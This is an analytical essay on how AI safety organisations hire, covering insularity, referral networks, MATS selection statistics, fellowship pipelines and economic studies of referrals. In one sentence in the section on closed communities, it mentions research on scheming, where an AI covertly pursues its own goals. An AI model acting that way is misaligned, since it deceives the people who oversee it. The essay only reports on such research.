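The groupthink claim needs evidence that graduates of a few universities disagree with each other less than a more mixed group would, and that their research is worse for it. Neither side has produced any. Four of the 17 experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) said that many people in AI safety don't think enough for themselves, but they blamed deference to a few leading thinkers rather than a shared education. Someone from an obscure college who has read the same books and forum posts as everyone else in the field may also think like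 them.

Criticism of credentials and criticism of networks can conflict. An employer that gave more weight to a doctorate from a mainstream machine-learning department and less to standing in the AI safety community would rely more on credentials, but it would probably hire people with a wider range of views about AI risk.

### Age, politics and jargon

Interviewers who screen for value alignment may instead be reacting to a candidate's age, politics or religious views. Geoffrey Miller, another commenter on gergo's post, said he had often met young people in effective altruism who assumed older people were closed-minded, unable to learn and hard to work with. He also said that candidates had to signal left-leaning politics, atheism and globalism, which have no logical connection to AI safety.

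Patrick Gruban, who had just turned 50 and works with Successif, which helps mid-career and senior professionals move into work on AI risk, disagreed. He had needed to learn the subject and how younger colleagues communicate, but that felt much like any change of field, and people were receptive to his ideas if he was open to theirs. He agreed that effective altruists lean left, but thought this was less true of AI safety non-profits than of those in other fields. It took him some time to realise that being the only person in the room with different views didn't make him unwelcome.

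Gruban conceded that organisations unaware of their own biases sometimes hire people very similar to their founders. He also got into the field himself, and people who didn't may have had a different experience.

gergo's post gives Miller some support on age. gergo writes that hiring managers will expect an older person's mind to be harder to change, and that this is probably true on average. A manager who acts on that average is judging a candidate by age, even if the manager sincerely sees it as a concern about alignment. On politics, the only evidence is two people's conflicting impressions. A researcher could learn more by sending employers matched applications that differ only in graduation year, or in a line about volunteering for a political party.

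Jargon should be easier to separate from substance. David Kristoffersson, the hiring manager who cares about ideas rather than vocabulary, suggested that the words still matter to people because using a group's language is a pleasant way to show they belong, and that it shuts other people out. He thought AI safety groups had done a bit too much hiring from within.

Insiders may not notice how they sound to outsiders. *An alignment journal* announced a planned research journal, and one reader said the post seemed to address LessWrong, an online forum where much of the field's discussion takes place, citing phrases such as "counterfactually positive impact" and "credibly status-accruing". The journal's founders replied that this was mostly how they talk, and promised to use more conventional wording. A civil servant reading a job advert in the same style might reasonably conclude that the employer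 was not looking for someone like them.

Kristoffersson's distinction between ideas and words doesn't settle how much agreement an employer should demand. He wants staff who take seriously both AI risk and the prospect that very capable AI will arrive fairly soon. A candidate who understands the arguments but rejects them could fail that requirement. Turning the candidate down seems fair if the job is planning the organisation's strategy, where the disagreement would come up every week. But a sceptic may be the better choice for a researcher whose job is to check the organisation's assumptions.

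### How a closed community judges research

If the same small community trains researchers, funds them, hires them and reads their drafts, mistakes its members share may go uncorrected. This is the main argument that closed hiring harms the field's work, apart from any effect on candidates.

In 2024, Ahmed and colleagues published a study of AI safety's "epistemic culture", the shared values and methods by which a group decides what it knows. According to a summary from CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy, they examined careers advice and web forums, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that building the community and producing its research reinforce each other. Members then take jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations, where they continue to influence the public debate about AI.

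The study gives a plausible account of how hiring could affect research. A student who gets careers advice, training and a job from people with the same view of AI risk has had few chances to hear a good argument against it. But the study describes a culture and doesn't measure its errors. Every scientific field has shared values and methods, and some fields work very well.

*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, a publication about AI, describes researchers and funders who live and work in the same few buildings. It notes that METR has hired people from Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours, and argues that people in such a setting can mistake groupthink for truth. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, which also funds much of the field the article criticises.

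One of its examples is mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model works internally. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in the field misguided and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Researchers in natural language processing complained that newcomers to interpretability kept reinventing existing methods because they didn't engage with academic venues. The article also quotes researchers who compare work on scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues its own goals, to the ape-language studies of 50 years ago. They worry that a small, close-knit set of authors may read too much into a model's behaviour.

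Insiders give several reasons for working outside academia:

- Universities can't easily provide the computing power and engineers needed to study the largest models, according to Adam Gleave, who founded FAR.AI.
- Academic publishing is slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields.
- Peer reviewers in computer science are unpaid and overworked, and some hand the job to ChatGPT.
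- People who already know each other can start work sooner. Alex Altair, who had recently vetted applicants for his research team, Dovetail, said it was "just so much easier" with someone he knew.

The first two are good reasons for doing some research outside universities, but they don't explain why an organisation should hire mostly people it knows. Only Altair's point is about hiring, and it concerns the employer's convenience. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, has listed the reasons that non-academic safety researchers gave him for not publishing in the usual venues. One was that they were already working with everyone they wanted to talk to, which is close to the critics' complaint.

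Eight of the 17 AI safety experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* called the field too insular. Two wanted better relations with AI ethics, which studies present harms such as biased decisions. Two wanted more contact with academia, and two said that people trained in computing and mathematics undervalued other disciplines. Holly Elmore suspected that some of the insularity was deliberate, because people wanted to work only with those who shared their views. The interviewer chose the experts partly for their diversity of opinion and spoke to them between March 2023 and February 2024, so eight out of 17 isn't an estimate of how many people in the field consider it too insular today.

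AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly publish separately. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They sorted authors by the keywords in their papers and found that 83.1% of co-authorships among those with at least two papers stayed within a group. If the authors who worked only on safety or only on ethics had paired up at random, about half of their collaborations would have stayed within a group. Just 5% of papers supplied more than 85% of the connections between the two fields.

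These figures measure co-authorship, and people usually write with others who study the same thing, so employers may have had little influence on them. Roytburg and Miller also left out preprints and forum posts, where much of the safety community publishes, so their data cover the more academic part of the field and may miss the most insular part.

Evidence on the quality of the research is much thinner. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) checked ten alignment papers for signs of careful practice. Nine discussed their limitations in some depth, and four reported worst-case or adversarial results. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Navaie coded the papers alone, as a pilot for a larger study, and gives an upper bound of about 28% for the true share of papers with independent verification.

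That result supports the critics less than it seems to. A new paper can rarely cite a replication of itself because other researchers haven't had time to do one. The pilot also has no comparison group, so it can't show that alignment papers do worse than other AI papers, let alone that hiring is the reason.

The planned journal is partly a response to these problems. In a later post, also called *An alignment journal*, its founders concede that feedback on forums is very uneven and that all but the most popular work often lacks deep expert review. They also describe traditional journals as slow, expensive and conservative, and say machine-learning conferences overemphasise short-term capabilities. They plan to pay reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 a paper and to recruit them from neighbouring disciplines as well as from the field.

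According to *The Alignment Journal*, the senior editors include professors at MIT, Stanford and University College London, and the founders planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026. For now the journal is unlikely to review work on the ethics or social effects of AI, so it won't do much to close the gap that Roytburg and Miller found. But outside reviewers could catch errors that a like-minded staff had missed, which would help the field's research without giving rejected candidates a better chance of a job.

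## How much hiring runs through personal networks

Nobody seems to have counted how AI safety organisations fill their posts, so the figures people quote for unadvertised hiring are guesses. There are better data on how applicants with well-placed referees do in an open hiring round, and a few numbers on fellows who go on to work for their mentors' employers.

### Guesses about unadvertised posts

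In April 2025, gergo wrote that he wouldn't be surprised if 30–50% of paid roles in the movement came about outside traditional open hiring rounds. He gave no count and said the exact figure was hard to know. His post draws on conversations with dozens of experienced professionals at effective altruism conferences. They could tell him about being rejected for advertised jobs, but probably not much about jobs they never heard of.

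His 30–50% range also covers more than referrals. It includes closed rounds, volunteers whom an organisation later starts paying, and people who get a small contract after meeting someone at a conference. It also includes people who raise money for their own projects, without an employer choosing them. If the rest of his guess is right, the share of jobs that employers fill through contacts is therefore lower than his range.

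gergo concluded that someone who applies only to advertised jobs cuts their chances of getting a role by about half. That is true at the top of his range for a person who would do equally well through adverts and contacts. Someone who knows nobody in the field loses much less by sticking to adverts, because they had little chance of getting the other jobs anyway.

Conor Barnes, who works at 80,000 Hours, replied the next day with the same general impression, but estimated that over 80% of senior hires happen without a public posting, compared with something like 20% of junior hires. 80,000 Hours runs a job board, so its staff have a good view of advertised jobs but not of unadvertised ones. The survey of 38 safety leaders that Barnes published later that year covered whom they planned to hire and which qualities were hardest to find, but not how they had filled previous jobs.

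The two guesses are compatible. If s is the share of all hires that are senior, Barnes's figures give

share without a posting = 0.8 × s + 0.2 × (1 − s) = 0.2 + 0.6 × s

This is 30% if a sixth of hires are senior and 50% if half are, which seems a plausible range. But Barnes had just read gergo's figure, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

The only count of advertised posts fits less well. Of the 69 adverts that AIS Hiring Snapshot collected on 17 June 2026, 46% had senior titles. If half of all hires are senior and Barnes's rates are right, only about 20% of adverts should be for senior posts. For Barnes's rates to produce 46%, about 77% of hires would have to be senior, and employers would then be filling two thirds of all posts without advertising.

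It would be a mistake to read much into that, because senior posts probably take longer to fill.

If senior adverts stay up three times as long as junior ones, a count on a single day would find about 43% senior adverts even if only a fifth of hires were senior. The sample is also small and covers only organisations whose hiring systems publish a machine-readable feed.

A post counted as early-career if its title had a word like "intern" or "junior" in it, or if the advert asked for two years' experience or less. Even under this generous definition, only about four adverts qualified. Only 11 of the 69 adverts gave a minimum number of years' experience, and the median minimum was four years. If Barnes is right that employers advertise most junior posts, these organisations had very few junior posts to fill that month. AIS Hiring Snapshot notes that much senior and network hiring never gets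 posted, but has no figures for it.

Even a perfect count of unadvertised posts wouldn't measure hiring through contacts, because a headhunter can fill an unadvertised post with a stranger, and an employer can advertise a post and then hire a former colleague of someone on the team.

### Referees in the MATS selection

MATS's summer 2026 selection shows how much contacts matter when anyone can apply. Each applicant could name up to two referees, and an AI system sorted the referees into eight types by workplace. MATS's *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* compares how often mentors' streams ranked applicants with each type of referee.

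Of the 250 applicants with a referee from an AI safety organisation, 49 (19.6%) were on at least one stream's list, compared with 7.2% of the other 1,953 applicants. Applicants with such a referee were therefore 2.7 times as likely to be listed. But only 11% of applicants had one, so about three quarters of those listed (140 of 189) had no referee from a safety organisation.

The size of the group limits how many of the rankings these referees can explain. If streams had ranked the 250 at the same rate as everyone else, about 18 of them would have made a list instead of 49. Even if the referee caused the entire difference of 31, that would account for only about a sixth of all ranked applicants. However, some of the other ranked applicants may have known mentors in ways that their choice of referee didn't reveal.

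The comparison with everyone else also exaggerates the gap. It includes 412 applicants with no categorised referee, of whom streams ranked only three. Many of them had dropped out before finishing a full application, so they had little chance regardless of whom they knew. The last column of the table leaves them out.

| Type of referee | Applicants | Ranked | Share ranked | Share ranked among all other applicants | Share ranked among others with a referee |
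| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI safety organisation | 250 | 49 | 19.6% | 7.2% | 8.9% |
| Government or policy organisation | 147 | 18 | 12.2% | 8.3% | 10.2% |
| Unknown | 76 | 9 | 11.8% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Academic, AI or machine learning | 772 | 87 | 11.3% | 7.1% | 9.7% |
| Academic, social science, humanities or policy | 223 | 23 | 10.3% | 8.4% | 10.4% |
| AI or machine-learning industry | 324 | 33 | 10.2% | 8.3% | 10.4% |
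| Academic, other science or engineering | 444 | 43 | 9.7% | 8.3% | 10.6% |
| Other industry | 296 | 13 | 4.4% | 9.2% | 11.6% |

In the fairer comparison, applicants with a safety referee did 2.2 times as well as others, and most other types of referee made little difference. The main exception was referees from unrelated industries. Applicants who named them did much worse, probably because they tend to have little research experience.

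MATS's written commentary describes government, policy and industry referees as a negative sign, but its own table shows the opposite for government and policy referees. Applicants with one did better than the rest by 3.9 percentage points in the full pool and by 2.0 points among people with a referee. The group had only 18 ranked applicants, so either difference could easily be chance. Still, these data give civil servants no reason to think that naming a colleague would hurt their application.

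None of this shows that having a safety referee caused the better result. Applicants with one have usually already done some safety work, perhaps on an unpaid project or in an earlier fellowship, and MATS's scoring rewarded that experience directly. They may also have had a better idea of which mentors to apply to, so they could have done better even if nobody had read their references.

Mentors could read the references at the last stage, so a warm assessment from someone they trusted may well have swayed them. But the AI's label shows only where the referee works, so an applicant whose referee called them mediocre counts the same as one whose referee called them the best student in years. MATS could learn more by hiding references from mentors in a random half of its streams and comparing which applicants the two halves ranked.

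Among late-stage applicants in the empirical track, having a safety referee was on its own a weak signal, only slightly better than chance (AUC 0.568, 95% confidence interval 0.533 to 0.607). MATS used 791 applicants for this analysis, although its own stage counts include only 638 empirical applicants at the last stage.

A low AUC is compatible with a large advantage for the few who have the signal. For a yes-or-no signal,

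AUC = 0.5 + (share of ranked applicants with it − share of unranked applicants with it) / 2

In the full pool, 26% of ranked applicants and 10% of unranked ones had a safety referee. This gives an AUC of only 0.58, even though applicants with a safety referee did 2.7 times as well in the same pool. The AUC is low because about 69% of pairs of one ranked and one unranked applicant are tied, usually because neither has a safety referee, and each tie counts as half. At the late stage, an AUC of 0.568 implies a gap of about 14 percentage points, slightly less than the 16 points in the full pool.

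A safety referee helps a mentor assess the minority of applicants who have one, but helps very little with everyone else. The number and type of referees together reached an AUC of 0.629. The composite score reached 0.68 among late-stage applicants, according to MATS.

MATS nevertheless recommends showing reviewers more prominently which applicants have a safety referee, and calls this the easiest way to tell whether someone is in the field. If mentors favor these applicants as a result, the gap will probably grow in later cohorts, whether or not the applicants do better research. Future analysts could then mistake the effect of this change for evidence that having a safety referee is a useful signal.

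### Who writes papers with whom

People who have written a paper together know something about each other's work, so co-authorship roughly shows who could vouch for whom. *What holds AI safety together?* (2026), by social science PhD students, maps co-authorship in 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025, written by 1,815 authors at 363 institutions.

They chose the papers by hand to capture what people in the field regard as its canon. They started with landmark papers, found more through X, online forums and the Google Scholar pages of prominent researchers, and checked the result against four expert reading lists. They then linked every pair of authors who had written a paper together and gave each link a weight of 1/√(n − 1), where n is the number of authors on the paper. A link from a two-author paper counts as 1 and a link from a ten-author paper as a third, which keeps papers with many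 authors from dominating the map.

Chains of co-authors linked over 95% of the authors to one another. People who had listed more than one affiliation were especially important in connecting the group. They made up less than 10% of all authors but over 60% of those who most often sat on the shortest chain between two others. Most of them had moved in mid-career rather than going into industry straight after a PhD.

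Elite universities were the most central institutions, meaning they collaborated most with other well-connected institutions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each produced more papers than any university but ranked much lower in centrality, which suggests they do more of their research in-house.

The 95% figure is less striking than it sounds because these papers have at least nine authors on average, and one person who appears on two papers connects both groups. Finding papers by following prominent researchers also tends to turn up ones that share an author. A broader search suggests a looser network. Roytburg and Miller searched conference papers on AI safety and ethics and found 20,690 authors, 78% of whom had only one paper in the collection.

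The universities' central position may also be partly an artefact of how affiliations are recorded. A commenter noted that MATS alone had contributed to about 185 papers, and that fellowship mentors come from other institutions. Fellows may also list their university as their affiliation for work done with a mentor at a company. The students agreed that this could distort the map and said they would check.

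Co-authorship is weak evidence of how people got their jobs. Colleagues often write together because one hired the other, so a link between two people at the same organisation may be a result of hiring rather than its cause. The finding about people with several affiliations has the same problem, because anyone who publishes at two employers will connect two groups of colleagues, whether they got the second job through a friend or an advert. The map also leaves out most people in operations, events and communications, who rarely write research papers.

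A better study would check whether new hires had co-authored work with someone at the organisation before they joined, and compare them with similar applicants who were rejected. Employers would have to share their applicant lists. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, an abstract for an August 2026 conference talk that seems to come from the same project, adds an analysis of job adverts. Adverts show how employers describe the people they want, who may differ from the people they hire.

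### From fellowship to job

Fellowships are the clearest case of employers hiring people whose work they have already seen. But only one of the main programmes seems to publish how many fellows later join their mentors' organisations.

In the Anthropic Fellows Program, fellows spend four months on a research project with Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic reports that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts later joined it full-time to work on AI safety. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025. Even if only half of them had finished when Anthropic calculated this figure, at least 35 were hired. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that Anthropic had 40 technical safety staff in total, so the fellowship must be a major source of new safety staff.

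Some of these fellows would probably have got a job at Anthropic anyway. In its advert for the programme, Anthropic asks for people interested in a full-time role there, so the fellows are unusually likely to apply for one and accept an offer.

It is also debatable whether this counts as hiring through a network. Anthropic advertises the fellowship and doesn't require a PhD, publications or previous machine-learning experience. Someone with no contacts in the field can apply, and four months later have a mentor inside the company who knows their work well. The open competition happens when people apply for the fellowship instead of when a job comes up. People who can't spare four months for a temporary position, or who need a job in operations, don't get the same opportunity.

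MATS doesn't publish an equivalent figure, but many of the organisations that supply its mentors also employ its alumni. Its call for applications to the summer 2026 programme names 11 organisations that supply mentors. MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* lists nine of them as employers of alumni, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, METR and Redwood Research. According to an earlier MATS call, more than 200 alumni were at organisations of this kind.

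In a small field, a lot of this overlap would happen by chance. Suppose one company hires a fifth of all fellows. A fifth of the fellows its staff mentored would end up working there even if mentors had no influence on hiring. The important figure is how far the real share exceeds a fifth, which MATS could calculate from records of each fellow's mentor and first employer.

The MATS website features four former fellows mentored by Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic. Two of them, Nina Panickssery and Johannes Treutlein, now work there too. The other two run safety research organisations, Marius Hobbhahn at Apollo Research and Jesse Hoogland at Timaeus. Hobbhahn says Apollo almost certainly wouldn't exist without MATS, because founders need to know and trust each other and the programme let them see each other's work first. Contacts made during a fellowship can therefore lead to new organisations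 as well as jobs at existing ones. But MATS presumably chose to feature these people because their careers had gone well.

Other programmes report where alumni went without linking them to their mentors. Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, says that over 80% of the first cohort of its five-month Astra fellowship now work full-time in AI safety, at organisations such as Redwood Research, METR and OpenAI. GovAI, which researches AI governance, lists Google DeepMind, the US Senate and Britain's AI Security Institute among the places its alumni went in 2025. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 alumni of several fellowships, does not establish which programmes send alumni to which AI companies.

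Alumni credit fellowships with more than contacts. In a survey by MATS in late 2025, 32 people said the programme had helped by improving their research or technical skills. Thirty mentioned a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. MATS writes that connections and a stronger CV dominate the answers, but skills were the most common answer. Alumni chose whether to respond, and successful ones were probably more likely to. The survey also can't show where fellows get hired, because its table puts 94% of respondents from the latest cohort at safety organisations and 100% at the biggest AI companies. Those figures can't both be right unless nearly everyone is counted in both categories.

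An earlier MATS survey of 72 alumni in 2024 found that 63% had met a research collaborator through the programme and 54% a mentor or adviser. One respondent was about to join Hubinger's team at Anthropic. But even after a well-connected programme, 39% said they would benefit from job recommendations.

A mentor's support didn't guarantee a job in 2024. That spring, 36 fellows began a four-month extension of their research. MATS had considered mentors' endorsements, funding and research plans when deciding whom to accept. About five months after the extension ended, MATS heard from 18 of the fellows. Six were doing independent research, four were in PhD programmes, three had no job and one worked at a technical safety organisation. Most had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned this and succeeded. One person got a technical job at such a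 company, but it wasn't in safety.

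## Whether degrees, employers and referees predict good work

AI safety organisations have published very little about whether the people they favour go on to do better work. MATS has compared applications with mentors' later ratings, but only for small groups. The larger studies come from other fields, some much closer to research hiring than others.

### What employers say about degrees

According to Anthropic's careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, about half of the company's technical staff had no previous machine-learning experience and about half have PhDs. Anthropic says it cares about "what you can do, not where you learned to do it". It advises applicants to put independent research, a thoughtful blog post or open-source work at the top of their CV.

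These figures don't show whether a PhD helps, because Anthropic doesn't say how many applicants have one. If a quarter of applicants have PhDs and half of new hires do, applicants with PhDs get jobs at three times the rate of other applicants. If half of applicants have PhDs, the two rates are equal. Even a threefold advantage wouldn't prove that Anthropic rewards the degree itself, since someone who has spent five years doing research will probably do better in a research interview.

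Google DeepMind has asked for a PhD in a technical field or equivalent practical experience for research scientists, while people without a PhD could become research engineers. A safety researcher there said some years ago that interviews tested skills rather than credentials, but that not every applicant got an interview. The researcher's recommendation would be enough to get someone an interview. Contacts can therefore influence who gets an interview even when the interview itself is fair.

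People who knew the company disagreed about whether engineers had less freedom to lead projects. The DeepMind researcher could name two engineers who were leading a project, and thought people with PhDs usually led because they were better at it. But if engineers do get fewer chances to lead, they will have weaker leadership records, and managers could take that as confirmation that the PhD matters.

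Rethink Priorities said it had noticed no link between elite degrees and success there, but this was only an impression. It had screened perhaps 10,000 people for over 50 posts without recording which universities they had attended, so nobody could calculate a correlation. A colleague found the claim surprising because five of the 12 people on one of the organisation's teams had been to Yale, Oxford, Cambridge or Chicago. If elite graduates did no better than others, close to half the applicants would have had to come from such universities too.

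The person who made the claim then found that 13 of 41 research and executive staff at Rethink Priorities (32%) had studied or worked at a top-25 university, and conceded that this might undercut the point. In a 2019 survey of the effective altruism movement, 22% had attended a top-20 university. If Rethink Priorities' applicants resembled the people in that survey, elite graduates were about 1.7 times as likely as others to get a job. But with only 41 staff, the underlying share could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 47%, so elite graduates may have had no advantage. The organisation could find out by asking applicants where they studied and hiding the answers from whoever marks the tests.

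### How well applications predicted mentors' ratings

MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* examines how much of the variation in mentors' ratings of fellows from three earlier cohorts could be explained by the fellows' applications. MATS used a coding-test score, level of education and counts of background items such as publications. For the two later cohorts, MATS also had reviewers' scores for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation to work on AI safety.

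A regression with many features and few people will explain some of the variation by luck. With n people and k features, even random numbers explain k/(n − 1) of it on average. The usual correction is

adjusted share = 1 − (1 − share explained) × (n − 1) / (n − k − 1)

MATS doesn't mention making this correction. The last column of the table applies it, assuming five features in the first cohort and nine in the others, as the method notes suggest.

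| Cohort | Fellows | Share of variation explained | Adjusted share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7.0 | 57 | 8% | none |
| 8.0 | 67 | 34% | 23% |
| 9.0 | 55 | 26% | 12% |

MATS summarises these results as "less than 25%", which is about right after adjustment but wrong for two of the three cohorts before it. In the first cohort, the real applications predicted no better than five columns of random numbers would have.

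No feature was a strong predictor in all three cohorts. Publication record was the most consistent, according to MATS, which recommends continuing to ask reviewers about it. Publications had at least some predictive value here, though defenders of references may well be right that a close collaborator knows more than a publication list can show.

Reviewers' judgements were better predictors than tallies of experience. MATS's *C5 — Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* compares the four review scores with counts of the background items an applicant was familiar with, had applied or was expert in. The review scores explained 16% and 18% of the variation in two cohorts, and the counts explained 5% and 6%. After the same correction, the review scores explained about 12% in each cohort and the counts about 1%. This suggests that counting an applicant's experience is a poor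 substitute for judging its quality, though it isn't a fair test of the whole 2026 scoring system, because the counts are a simplified version of it.

The ratings are an imperfect measure of good work. Mentors rated each fellow's domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and mission alignment, and MATS averaged the four. The last two are close to context and value alignment, so a well-connected fellow could get a higher average without doing better research. A single overall impression accounted for 60–70% of the variation across the four ratings, which suggests mentors who liked a fellow rated them higher on all four. Many mentors had also chosen the fellows they were rating.

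MATS left university names, past employers and referees out of these regressions. It examined referees separately in *D3 — Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?*, using the only cohort for which it had both mentor ratings and referees' workplaces. Fellows with a referee from an AI safety organisation got modestly better ratings, but other features of their applications accounted for most of the difference. MATS warns against reading much into this result because it comes from one small cohort. Still, it fits the idea that such a referee mostly indicates experience that an employer can see elsewhere in the application.

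These data show only where referees work, so they don't test the main claim for references, which is about what a trusted referee says. Once mentors have rated the summer 2026 fellows, MATS could have someone who hasn't seen the ratings score the text of each reference, then check whether the scores predict the ratings. It could also check whether referees who had recommended earlier fellows were more accurate than first-time referees.

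### Why a good signal can look useless

MATS could only study people it had accepted. This causes a problem called range restriction, which makes selection signals look weaker than they are.

Suppose a test has a correlation of 0.50 with later performance among all applicants, and a programme accepts the 5% with the highest scores. Everyone accepted has a high score, and the spread of their scores (the standard deviation) is only 0.37 times the spread in the full pool. If r is the correlation in the full pool and u is this ratio, the correlation among those accepted is

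r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²) = 0.50 × 0.37 / √(0.75 + 0.25 × 0.37²) ≈ 0.21

The test is as good as before, but it now seems to explain 4% of the variation in performance instead of 25%. The effect is large even for much less selective programmes.

| Share of applicants accepted | Spread of scores compared with full pool | Correlation among those accepted | Variation explained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
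| 100% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 25% |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.33 | 11% |
| 20% | 0.47 | 0.26 | 7% |
| 5% | 0.37 | 0.21 | 4% |

A correlation of 0.21 is also hard to detect in a small group. With 60 fellows, a test at the usual standard of statistical significance would miss it almost two times in three. MATS gave offers to between 5% and 6% of its summer 2026 applicants, so even a fairly good signal might look weak among its fellows.

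The effect on any one signal is probably smaller in practice, because MATS doesn't accept people on a single score. But selecting on several strengths causes another distortion. An applicant who got in despite a poor coding test probably had another strength, such as an impressive paper. Fellows with low coding scores will therefore tend to be unusually strong in other ways, which can push the correlation between coding scores and performance down to zero or below.

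That matters for the coding test, which MATS now recommends dropping or giving less weight. MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* covers three cohorts in which test scores predicted admission fairly well (AUC 0.70 to 0.78) but had almost no correlation with mentors' ratings. Three results near zero are a good reason to doubt the test, but they don't show that it would fail to identify people who can't program, because few such people became fellows. To find out, MATS would have to accept some applicants regardless of their coding scores.

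MATS's *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports another near-zero correlation, between MATS's composite score and marks on a separate take-home test. Only 87 people had taken the test, and MATS expects the correlation would be higher across all applicants.

*Admissions to MD-PhD programs* (Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study in medicine, used the records of 4,659 graduates of US programmes that combine a medical degree with a doctorate to train doctors to do research. Neither university grades nor scores on the medical admissions test predicted how long people took to finish, how much research they later did or whether they took research-friendly jobs. Combining these measures with age, sex and other facts about the applicants didn't help.

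Everyone in the national data had been admitted to a selective programme and finished it. In 2022, people who started such programmes had an average grade of 3.82 out of 4, compared with 3.68 for all applicants. Brass and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to the range of grades and scores found among graduates. An admissions committee could reasonably use the finding to justify ignoring small differences between strong applicants, but not to justify accepting people with very low grades. The outcomes also mostly reflect choice of career, and someone who left research for private practice may have been an excellent researcher.

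People can use range restriction to excuse any signal that fails to predict good work. Someone who believes in elite degrees could say that degrees look unimportant among MATS fellows only because MATS has already selected for ability, and someone who believes in coding tests could say the same about test scores. Neither can work out the true correlation without knowing how much their signal varied in the full applicant pool and how much it influenced selection.

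### Whether referred workers do better

*The value of hiring through employee referrals*, by Burks, Cowgill and colleagues, examined personnel records from nine large firms in trucking, call centres and high technology. Referred applicants had similar skills to other applicants but were more likely to get a job offer and to accept it. Once hired, they were about as productive as their colleagues on most measures, although referred truck drivers had fewer accidents.

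Referrals can help an employer predict good work even if referred hires perform no better than others, because the employer may already have given referrals the right weight. Suppose an employer scores applicants out of 100, adds 10 points for a referral because referred people perform better than their CVs suggest, and hires everyone with at least 70. A referred applicant who scored 60 before the bonus and a stranger who scored 70 both just get in, and if the bonus is the right size, they will do equally good work. If the bonus is too large, referred staff near the cut-off will do worse than strangers near it, and if it is too small, they will do better.

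The firms in this study favoured referred applicants, and on most measures the referred workers were no less productive than others. This is mild evidence that the referrals contained useful information, because referred workers should have been less productive if the firms had favoured them only to please existing staff.

Pallais and Sands (2016), in *Why the Referential Treatment?*, avoided the problem by hiring nearly every applicant. They advertised simple jobs on oDesk, an online freelancing site now called Upwork. They first hired experienced workers in the Philippines and asked them to recommend others. They then invited the recommended workers and a random sample of other Filipino workers to apply, and hired every applicant who asked for $3 an hour or less. 68% of the referred workers applied, compared with 6% of the others.

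Four months later, the researchers set up a firm under a different name and offered the same people another job. The referrers had no connection with this firm. For five days, workers had to look at three musicians' Twitter pages and answer ten questions. Referred workers submitted their answers on 76% of the days and the others on about 66%. When the firm invited everyone to continue, 82% of referred workers applied, compared with 62% of the others. The two groups did not clearly differ in accuracy.

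Employers couldn't have predicted most of this from CVs. The gap in submissions barely changed when Pallais and Sands compared workers with similar experience, feedback scores and other listed characteristics. The most informative referrals came from people who performed well themselves and knew the worker well, according to *The Effect of Referrals in an Online Labor Market*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials. This supports a narrow case for relying on referrals from good staff who know the candidate well.

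In another experiment, some workers learned that their referrer would see their results every day, and their referrers understood that these results could affect a promotion. These workers did no better than those whose referrers would never see their results. So referred workers did better because of who they were rather than because they didn't want to embarrass a friend. The experiment didn't test whether referrers choose more carefully when their own reputation is at stake, because they made their recommendations before learning about the daily results or the promotion.

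A third experiment paired people to write slogans for public health and safety campaigns. Each partner had different information, so they had to talk to produce a good slogan. Referred workers did substantially better with their own referrer than with someone else's. Small research teams also depend on communication, so the result gives some support to Altair's remark that it was easier to work with someone he knew. But the advantage comes from the two people working together, so it would disappear if the referrer left or the new person joined another team.

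The oDesk jobs mostly required workers to turn up and answer simple questions, which is very different from choosing a research question. Referrers also knew almost nothing about the work, so they couldn't recommend people who were especially suited to it. A safety researcher who recommends a former collaborator for a particular project can judge who suits it, so they may provide better information. But oDesk employers often hired without an interview. A safety organisation that already sets work tests and interviews candidates has less left to learn from a referral.

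### Whom people leave out when they recommend someone

A referral can be accurate about the person recommended and still leave out someone equally good. *Do Job Networks Disadvantage Women?* (Beaman, Keleher and Magruder, 2015) reports a test of this in Malawi, where a research organisation was recruiting people to carry out surveys. The organisation advertised with posters, and 38% of applicants were women. After a half-day of tests, each applicant could earn a fee by recommending a friend or relative. The researchers randomly assigned applicants to recommend a man, a woman or anyone they liked.

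When people could choose freely, only 30% of those they recommended were women. Women recommended women 43% of the time, while men recommended women 23% of the time. Yet men who had to recommend a woman found someone as often as men who had to recommend a man, and overall the women they found were just as likely to pass the tests. So the men knew suitable women but usually chose not to recommend them.

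Women's recommendations didn't make up for this, because the people they recommended were less likely to pass. Beaman and colleagues found that women made up 35% of the qualified applicants who responded to the posters and 28% of those who came through referrals. That gap is small enough to be chance, but the gap in how often men and women recommended women is not.

The researchers also varied the fee. Some applicants got a fixed amount, while others got a small payment plus a bonus if the person they recommended passed. With the bonus, men who had to recommend a man chose people about 25 percentage points more likely to pass, a large improvement given that about half normally passed. So these men had useful knowledge about their friends, but without the bonus they hadn't been recommending the best one. The women whom men recommended were no more likely to pass with the bonus, perhaps because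 men knew less about women's abilities. The bonus also didn't lead men who could choose freely to recommend more women.

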